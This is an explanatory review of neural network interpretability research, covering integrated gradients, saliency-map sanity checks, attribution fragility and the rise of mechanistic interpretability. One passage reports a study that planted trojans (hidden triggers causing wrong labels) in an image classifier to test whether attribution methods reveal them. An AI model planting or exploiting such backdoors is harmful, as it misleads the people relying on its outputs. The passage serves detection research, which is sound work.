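The chemistry network predicts whether a molecule will act on a target such as an enzyme. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs together contributed −3%. These percentages are meaningful because of completeness, which means that the contributions of all the inputs add up to the whole score.

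In a related chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond had to contribute equally. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method is useful, because they confirmed the fault by examining the design, whereas for the translations they could only report that the attributions made intuitive sense.

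### Choosing a baseline

An attribution depends on the baseline as well as on the photograph. With a black baseline, a black pixel has the same value in both images, so (x_i − x_i′) is zero and the pixel gets no attribution, whatever its gradient. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a blackbird, whose black feathers presumably help the network to recognize it.

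The two-pixel classifier from earlier, S = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose the first pixel is black (0) and the second is grey (0.5). With a black baseline, the first pixel gets 0 and the second gets −0.5. With a white baseline, the first pixel gets −3 and the second gets +0.5. Both answers are complete, but they explain different changes, since the image's score is 0.5 lower than a black image's and 2.5 lower than a white one's.

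Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. The baseline should also contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope with tiny adversarial changes can have a score of zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, its own features would affect the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that random noise meets this condition as well as a black image does, and prefer black partly because it can show edges more cleanly. For text, they set the numbers that represent each word to zero, although this does not correspond to any real sentence.

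Other researchers replaced the single baseline with several. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a tutorial that averages the results for black and white baselines, and a method by Erion and colleagues that averages over training photographs, on the grounds that a black image is unlike anything the network has seen. DeepSHAP likewise averages DeepLIFT's results over several baselines, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). The attributions then add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baselines. Averaging makes a black pixel's attribution depend less on one arbitrary choice, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines.

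Sundararajan and Najmi answer that being able to choose the baseline can be useful. If a bank refuses someone a loan, a baseline with the same age as the applicant gives age an attribution of zero, so the explanation covers only things that the applicant could change. This answer works well when people know which comparison they care about, but much less well for photographs, where nobody has a particular reason to compare a blackbird with a black image. The effect of the choice also varies in practice. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognize poisonous mushrooms from a table of their characteristics, and found that changing the baseline only slightly altered the weight and order of the top features.

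### Is integrated gradients the only method that fits?

Other methods also satisfy sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness, so Sundararajan and colleagues added more axioms. Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks equal the same weighted sum of their attributions. Another axiom, often called dummy, gives zero attribution to any input that the function never depends on. They claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual input, satisfy these two axioms together with implementation invariance and completeness. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, which requires two inputs to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and their values are equal in both the actual input and the baseline.

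Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample to the symmetry claim. Symmetry restricts the path only when the two inputs have equal values and equal baselines. At (2, 3) the values differ, so a method could take a curved path and still satisfy symmetry, as long as it took the straight line at points such as (2, 2). They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to stop using straight lines.

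Lundstrom and colleagues found a more serious problem with the claim about path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues had taken it from an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a project. The theorem assumes that the cost never falls when someone demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. These conditions can fail for neural networks, because raising an input can lower the output. The theorem covers only paths on which no input reverses direction, and without the economic conditions, other paths also satisfy the axioms. For x₁x₂, suppose a path raises x₁ to 4, raises x₂ to 3, and then lowers x₁ to 2. The first input gets −6 and the second gets 12. These add up to 6, as completeness requires, but a negative share for x₁ makes little sense when raising x₁ never lowers the product. Lundstrom and colleagues ruled out such cases with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under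 which no attribution may be negative if moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. With this axiom added, every method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is a path method on which no input reverses direction, or an average of several such methods.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then repaired the argument for the straight line. It required attributions to stay the same when an input's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. For the product at (2, 3), measuring x₁ in units of 2 and x₂ in units of 3 turns the point into (1, 1). The inputs are now equal, so symmetry requires the straight line, and changing the units back keeps it straight. The same argument works for any number of inputs if the method uses a single path that never turns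 back.

Their other proofs don't assume a path. One uses proportionality, which requires each input's share to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. This is why integrated gradients divides (5 + 1)³ into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one. Another starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the Shapley value gives each input half, but integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 because x₁ is 100 of the 101 factors.

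Sound proofs now show that integrated gradients is the only method with certain combinations of properties. The proofs matter only to someone who wants those properties, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for dividing costs than for explaining networks. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

The gradient can fluctuate sharply along the straight line, which adds noise to the map, so some researchers have since used other paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), for example, adapts the path to the network. The map can also change greatly when a photograph changes too little for anyone to notice. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) reduced this effect by changing how the network is trained.

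### Interactions between inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed how inputs interact or what logic the network uses. For example, the sum 1.5x₁ + x₂ and the product x₁x₂ both equal 6 at (2, 3), and integrated gradients gives 3 to each input in both cases. But setting x₁ to zero would lower the sum to 3 and the product to 0. Someone with only the attributions could not tell whether the network adds its inputs or multiplies them.

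Implementation invariance also means that f and g always get the same attributions, even though one subtracts 1 after the rectifier on x₁ and the other subtracts it before. To find that difference, researchers have to examine the units between the inputs and the output, and from 2018 some of them applied integrated gradients to those units as well.

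## Do saliency and attribution maps reflect what the network computes?

A map is faithful if it correctly shows how a particular network's output depends on its input. A faithful map should change when a change to the network affects the output, and stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. The pixels it ranks highest should also affect the output more than other pixels do. From 2017 on, researchers ran experiments to test methods against these requirements, and most of the best-known methods failed at least one test.

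People can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because they will probably approve of a map that marks the dog even if the network relied on the lawn. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading a map's appearance can be with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training, so it can't explain a classifier's output. Yet its pictures looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps and sometimes marked just the features that seemed relevant to the label.

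### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. They randomized the weights one layer or block at a time, starting at the output layer, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. After each step they made the maps again and compared them with the originals, by eye and with measures such as rank correlation. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

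In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorized the shuffled labels, matching them on over 95% of the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing what the correctly trained network learned about the relation between images and labels.

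Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. Neither did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. In the shuffled-label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed, but they still gave most of the digit positive relevance, so a person might have accepted them.

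The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. In both methods' maps for a photograph of a bird, its outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

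This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Take a row of four pixels from a white digit on a black background, with values 0, 1, 1, 0. If the trained network's gradient is (0.4, 0.9, 0.7, −0.3), gradient times input is (0, 0.9, 0.7, 0). If a random network's gradient is (−0.8, −0.5, 0.6, 0.2), the product is (0, −0.5, 0.6, 0). Without the signs, both maps show the same white stroke, because a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are. The digit's shape in the maps therefore comes from the input image and is not evidence of what the network computes.

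### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found that deconvolutional pictures barely depend on the unit they start from. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, beginning with a small convolutional network with random weights. They proved that when such a network has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it starts from.

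For example, suppose a two-pixel patch is (1, 0) and the four filters are (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). Only the first two filters give a positive sum, so only their units are active. If the signal returning to each unit is 1, guided backpropagation adds the two active filters and gets (1.6, 0), which is the original patch at higher contrast. With many random filters, the parts of the active filters that don't match the patch cancel out in the same way.

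The gradient also uses only active units, but it keeps negative signals, and in a random network about half of the signals are negative. If the second signal is −1, the sum is (0, 1.2), which is unrelated to the patch. So the gradient of a random network is noise. The deconvolutional network discards negative signals but keeps positive ones whether or not the unit was active. If all four signals are 1, it adds all four filters and gets (0, 0). With max pooling, the deconvolutional network behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the switches mostly point to active units.

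Small filters make it easy to recover the image this way. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer with filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours needs at most about a thousand filters to produce a fairly accurate copy. A fully connected network, where each unit receives the whole image, gave a worse picture with 70,000 units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

The proof covers only random weights, and the extension to trained networks is an approximation. In a trained VGG-16, the convolutional layers filter out some parts of the photograph, such as areas without edges, which explains why the pictures look so clean. But the filtering is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues used each method to make maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The two gradient maps differed much more than those from either of the other methods. Nie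 and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two stayed almost the same.

### Shifting every input by a constant

The opposite kind of test changes something that should make no difference. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with pixel values from −1 to 0, and adjusted the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

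The same approach works for the two-pixel classifier S = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2. If 1 is subtracted from both pixels, the classifier S = 3x₁ − x₂ + 4 gives the same scores. An image with both pixels at 0.5 becomes one with both at −0.5, and its score is 3 either way. The gradient is still (3, −1). But gradient times input changes from (1.5, −0.5) to (−1.5, 0.5), so the first pixel, which seemed to raise the score, now seems to lower it.

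In the digit networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps before and after the shift, because they depend on the weights, while gradient times input gave different ones. Integrated gradients also gave different maps with an all-zero baseline, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. It gave the same map when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, which moved with the shift. But this baseline also failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every input instead of a single number, and the checkerboard appeared in the map.

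Adding the checkerboard to the baseline too would have left the differences between image and baseline unchanged, and so the attributions as well. The test therefore shows that a baseline is meaningful only relative to how the data are coded, not that the formula for integrated gradients is wrong. Someone who copies a default baseline without checking how the data are coded can get a misleading map. Guided backpropagation passes this test despite failing the previous one, so passing any single test is weak evidence that a method is faithful.

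### Changing the photograph imperceptibly

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to a photograph that would alter its attribution map without altering its label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, and tested gradient maps, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Their program changed each pixel slightly, in up to 300 steps. Depending on the attack, it lowered the importance of the top pixels, moved the centre of the map, or concentrated the map in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the photograph correctly.

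Random noise alone changed the maps substantially. After every pixel was randomly raised or lowered by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. Deliberately chosen pixel changes had a larger effect. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

As with adversarial examples, many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the map. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a network with one unit, the change that most disturbs the map also disturbs the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that most disturbs the map can be almost unrelated to the one that most disturbs the prediction, so the map can change while the predicted label stays the same.

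Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the methods may still be working correctly. A saliency map measures how sensitive the output is to changes in one particular image, and the network's sensitivities really do differ between the original photograph and the altered one, so both maps may be correct. This seems right, at least for gradient maps. But it means a doctor can't assume that a map for one scan applies to a nearly identical scan, so a correct map may still be of little use.

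### Removing the top pixels and retraining

Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected the more direct test of deleting a map's top pixels, because the altered photographs look unnatural. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this by retraining. In every training and test image, they replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and then trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch. They repeated the training five times for each setting, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs.

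The network's normal accuracy on ImageNet was 76.68%. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the strangeness of the altered images rather than the missing information. In an artificial dataset where only four of 16 inputs mattered, even the worst possible ranking of the inputs looked good without retraining. With retraining, accuracy held steady until removal reached the four that mattered.

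Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking or an edge detector, and often did worse than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random on all three datasets: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the maps. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, but Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the two variants worked so well.

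The test has a weakness, which Hooker and colleagues partly acknowledge. It evaluates a retrained network, not the one that produced the map. If a classifier recognizes cars only by the left wheel, a correct map will mark that wheel. But when the left wheel is deleted from every photograph, a retrained classifier can learn to use the right wheel. Its accuracy then stays high, and the correct map gets a poor score.

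The test may also favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on small photographs and found that accuracy did not drop for integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, did much better, as it had in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). But when the 2021 study blurred its own method's maps, their score rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirmed that the test has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, although it is still striking that popular methods could not beat a random ranking.

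### What the impossibility theorem proves

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that complete methods can be no better than guessing for this purpose.

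With a single input, the reason is easy to see. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 2, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

The attribution must be 1 in every case, because completeness requires it to equal the difference between the two outputs. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradient at 2 is 0.5, 0 or −1, so it distinguishes the three models.

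The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. For any two ways the output could depend on one input near the actual image, such as rising and falling, there are two models that behave in these ways and give that input the same attribution. So if a test based on the attribution correctly identifies rising models with probability p, it isn't guaranteed to correctly identify falling models with probability above 1 − p, which is no better than random guessing.

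The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the region around the image that the question is about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, like the third model in the table. Reasonably large networks with rectifiers meet this condition. If the model is known to be linear, the theorem doesn't apply.

Trained networks could in principle avoid these bad cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. On both questions, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images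 every method was about as good as guessing.

### Were these fair tests?

One possible defense of integrated gradients is that it was never meant to answer these questions. It divides up the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. In the table, that difference is 1 for all three models, so the attribution of 1 is correct. Similarly, the gradient was never meant to identify the pixels whose removal would most reduce a retrained network's accuracy.

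This defence justifies the formulas but not many of their uses. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join the trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem rules out this kind of inference unless the researchers know more about the model. Anyone who uses attributions to decide which patients to admit needs to know what would change if the rule changed, and an attribution can be correct by its own definition without showing this.

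The randomization tests have drawn more technical objections. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images used. In a photograph with a single object in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the same edges, which would make their maps similar. The study used images that contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. On this evidence, the randomization test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. The result doesn't refute Nie and colleagues, who compared different classes within one network rather than differently trained networks.

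Researchers also dispute how to compare the maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some numerical measures detected a difference between original and randomized maps that looked almost identical to a person. The verdict on a method can therefore depend on the measure, and on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the attribution values. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects to randomizing the network from the top layer down. Adebayo and colleagues had presented their tests as a first check, not a final verdict. A method that fails may be unsuitable for some tasks, but passing proves little, because meaningless noise computed from the weights would also pass.

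### Finding planted faults

An imperfect map may still help someone find faults in a network. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested this by building in faults and checking whether the maps revealed them. The maps could show that a classifier was relying on the background of a photograph, but they did not reliably identify mislabeled training examples. People asked to judge whether a network was defective relied mainly on its predictions and failed to recognize defective networks from the maps.

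Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) set a harder task in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes the network give a particular wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears, such as a small patch in the picture. They tried 16 attribution methods on photographs containing the triggers, which the methods often failed to highlight. The task would be harder still in practice, because someone who doesn't know the trigger has no photographs of it to make maps from.

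In the same year, Stephen Casper reviewed attribution research in a series of essays called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that researchers had mostly evaluated these methods poorly, that the methods tended to do badly on practical tasks, and that even a correct map is of little use to an engineer. The trojan results support his claim about practical tasks. His last claim is too strong as a general rule, since attributions helped Sundararajan and colleagues find the design fault in their chemistry network, even if they only showed where to look.

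Studies from 2025 mostly examine whether new maps pass the old tests, and much less whether the maps help anyone. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, presents a classifier called HiT that produces its own maps of the important patches in a photograph. Randomizing its weights changed the maps a lot by one measure and somewhat less by another. The paper concludes that the marked regions are what the model really sees, but the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

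The best-supported use of a map is to choose what to test next. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs, which directly measures effects that can only be guessed at from attributions. Testing every pixel of a large photograph this way takes too long, whereas a gradient map needs only one backward pass. If a map highlights the watermark on an X-ray, a researcher can change the watermark on a few hundred X-rays and see whether the model's diagnosis changes.

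## Which ideas of mechanistic interpretability were already present before 2018, and which were missing?

The early methods show what a unit responds to, or which pixels affect the output, but they do not explain how a network builds a car detector out of detectors for wheels and windows. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), by six researchers at OpenAI, proposed looking for such explanations in the network's weights. Their research programme, called Circuits, grew into mechanistic interpretability. Some of its ideas dated back to the 1980s, but others had hardly been tried before 2018.

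### Three claims about neural networks

The essay makes three claims:

- **Features:** The basic parts of a network are features, which are properties of the input such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. Often the direction is just a single unit.
- **Circuits:** Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can work out what these circuits compute.
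- **Universality:** Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative. They modelled the list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. They acknowledged that other researchers had already suggested something like their own first and third claims, which leaves circuits as the main new idea.

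### Reading a car detector from its weights

InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) has a unit that responds to cars. Network dissection could label this unit "car". Olah and colleagues instead examined the weights connecting it to features in earlier layers. They found that the unit responds to windows in the upper part of its filter and wheels in the lower part. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) also listed a car-body detector among the unit's inputs.

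An example with made-up weights shows what such a claim involves. Suppose windows add 2 to the car unit's sum in the upper half of the filter and subtract 1 in the lower half. Wheels add 2 in the lower half and subtract 1 in the upper half. The unit then adds a bias of −3 and applies a rectifier.

| Picture | Windows | Wheels | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | +2 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
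| Bicycle | 0 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Upside-down car | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0 |

The unit responds only when both parts are present and in the right places. If someone swaps the two wheel weights, an upright car gives 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit no longer responds to it. A picture with windows and wheels both at the top would now activate the unit. Anyone who understands the circuit can predict both changes before running the network, but someone who knows only the label "car" can't predict either.

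Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits can be tested in this way, by editing the weights and checking the prediction. In 2020 this was still largely a plan. They reported no edits to the car unit's weights and left editing another circuit, for dogs' heads, to a later article.

Olah and colleagues' best evidence concerned a family of units that detect curves, each at a different angle. The weights between an early curve detector and a later one at the same angle form a small grid in which the positive weights trace a curve. The researchers used their understanding of these weights to write new ones by hand, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This is a demanding test, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced units that behaved differently.

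Any account of the car unit also depends on the units below it. If the "wheel" unit detects any dark circle, the car unit detects dark circles under windows. Olah addressed this worry by comparing a network to a computer program that exists only as machine code, since training never produces readable source code. The weights are the program's instructions, and a visualization of a unit is only a helpful name for a variable. Researchers who doubt the name can examine the weights that produce the unit and trace them back through earlier units to the pixels, though Olah admitted that this takes a lot of work.

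A network's weights can show how a unit detects something, which a label for the unit does not. InceptionV1, for example, contains a unit that detects a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues found two separate pathways leading to it through several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and the final unit responds to either. The label "dog head" would fit equally well if the unit responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

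### Polysemantic units and superposition

Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated unit. They called this superposition.

Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, and the network must represent three things.

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
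| Labrador | 1 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three. ReLU(A − B) is 1 only for the Labrador, ReLU(B − A) is 1 only for the poodle, and ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 only for the car. The network has stored three features in two units. But if a Labrador and a poodle appear together, both units are at 1 and the next layer detects a car, so the arrangement works only if the features rarely appear together. Olah and colleagues think networks use superposition to save units for more important tasks.

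Units A and B are polysemantic because each responds to a breed of dog and also to cars. One real unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it doesn't seem to be detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share. The dog-head unit isn't polysemantic, because it responds to two views of the same thing.

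Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which researchers can't examine separately. In his 2023 talk, Olah said that the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability for safety increasingly seemed to depend on solving superposition. Researchers can't rule out unexpected behavior in a network that may contain features they haven't found.

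The best evidence for superposition comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial features that researchers choose. According to Olah, a toy model with a two-dimensional layer represents only two features if all the features are always present. As the features become rarer, the model represents more of them, up to five. He described the evidence for large models as only suggestive.

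### What earlier researchers had found

The idea that units have recognizable meanings is much older than deep learning. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn representations spread across many units, in which individual units encode recognizable features of a concept. Also in 1986, Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network can represent one concept across several units. By the end of 2014, work by Zeiler and Fergus and the study of scene networks had described meaningful units and a hierarchy from edges to objects in image classifiers.

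Researchers soon found meaningful units in recurrent networks too, so such units were not limited to photographs or convolutional networks. Recurrent networks read a text piece by piece and carry their activations forward from one step to the next. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei in 2015 and Li and colleagues in 2016 inspected units of these networks by hand. Barez and colleagues report that these studies found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length, negation and grammatical structure, although nobody had trained the networks to represent these things. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described a single unit that tracked sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative.

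Researchers had considered directions as well as single units, as Szegedy and colleagues did with random combinations of units in 2013. That same year, Mikolov and colleagues popularized a way to represent words as lists of numbers that can be added and subtracted to solve analogies. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) see a clear influence of this work on later methods that steer a language model by adding a direction to its activations.

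Polysemantic units were also known before 2018. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites reports of them from 2015 and 2016, and Olah helped describe one in the 2017 work on feature visualization.

The third claim, universality, has precedents too. Olah and colleagues credit *Convergent learning* (2015), by Li, Yosinski and colleagues, with showing that different networks can develop units whose activations are highly correlated. They also cite SVCCA, a 2017 method which was used to find similarities between whole layers. But correlation doesn't establish that two units detect the same thing, since a unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies would often be active on the same photographs. A better test would be to work out what a unit detects in each network and then compare the weights that produce it.

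Olah and colleagues had not done this systematically either. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image classifiers, including AlexNet, and in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet, but they called this evidence anecdotal. The 2020 essay therefore added a clearer standard of proof for universality and some promising examples, which did not meet that standard.

The closest early precedent for circuits came from recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues describe work from 1992 and 1996 in which Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite state automata from these networks. A finite state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, a machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1. Someone who extracts this automaton from a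 network knows the procedure the network follows and can check it on new strings. This is reverse engineering in much the same sense as today, but it describes the network's overall states rather than the features and weights that produce them.

The evidence for curve detectors gives a rough idea of how much the Circuits programme inherited. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these units really detect curves. Four of them need no weights:

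- Images optimized to activate the units contain curves.
- The photographs that activate the units most strongly also contain curves.
- The units respond to drawings of curves at the right angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- As a photograph rotates, one unit's response fades and that of the unit for the next angle grows.

"Zoom In" (2020) gives seven arguments that certain units in a vision network detect curves. The first uses feature visualization, which dates from 2009. The next three use example images, drawings and rotations, which Olah and colleagues describe as classic methods of visual neuroscience. The last three use circuits. Researchers can read how the weights build the curve detectors, check that later units use them to detect things like circles and spirals, and rebuild them by hand.

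### What was missing in 2017

The main thing missing was an explanation that follows the weights from one feature to the next. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, write that attribution methods "still neglect the model's internal architecture". This is slightly unfair to methods like the deconvolutional network, whose calculations pass through every layer, but the result is a picture of the input that leaves out the intermediate steps. The picture may highlight a wheel without showing which unit detected it or how that unit's output was combined with others.

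Feature visualization and network dissection describe the units inside a network but reveal little about how one unit produces another. Sharkey and colleagues still place both in the mechanistic line of research because, in their view, attribution aims to explain why a network made one decision, while mechanistic work aims to explain how it solves a whole class of problems. A list of features is a start on the second kind of explanation, but it is like a list of a program's variables without the instructions that connect them. Olah began trying to explain units in terms of their weights only in 2018.

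Tests that change internal activations were also rare before 2018. Researchers working on image classifiers mostly changed the photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square, or removed whole layers and retrained the network. In 2018, Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. published experiments that switched off single units. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many studies of single units in language research confirmed their findings with interventions, but five of the six they list date from 2019 or 2020.

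Activation patching is a more precise kind of intervention. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. For example, suppose a language model completes a sentence about Paris with "France" and one about Rome with "Italy". If copying one activation from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the answer to "France", that activation carries information about the country. Switching the unit off could have shown only that the model's answer depends on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first use of the technique on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues, neither of which was part of the Circuits programme.

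In 2017, researchers also had no reliable way to separate features that share the same units. Even Zoom In only suggested possible solutions, such as "unfolding" a network into one with purer units or training networks without polysemantic units. Researchers later most widely adopted the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In the earlier example, the list would contain a direction for Labradors (1, 0), one for poodles (0, 1) and one for cars (1, 1). Activations of 1 and 1 could mean either a car or a Labrador and a poodle, and the autoencoder uses the car direction because that description needs fewer directions.

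By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of weights. The mathematics came from decades of research on sparse coding, which they trace to a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field. So the missing tool existed in some form before 2018, but nobody had applied it to this problem on a large scale. The method still leaves questions open. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once, and that checking the results with interventions takes a lot of resources.

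### How the name arose

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate his work from saliency maps. In two 2024 posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he explains that many of his colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that all interpretability research was worthless. Olah wanted a name that would persuade such skeptics to reconsider his work on circuits.

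This is a recollection from several years later, but it fits the timing, since Olah began reading weights in 2018, the year Adebayo and colleagues published their sanity checks. At OpenAI he used the name "mechanistic interpretability" for the goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

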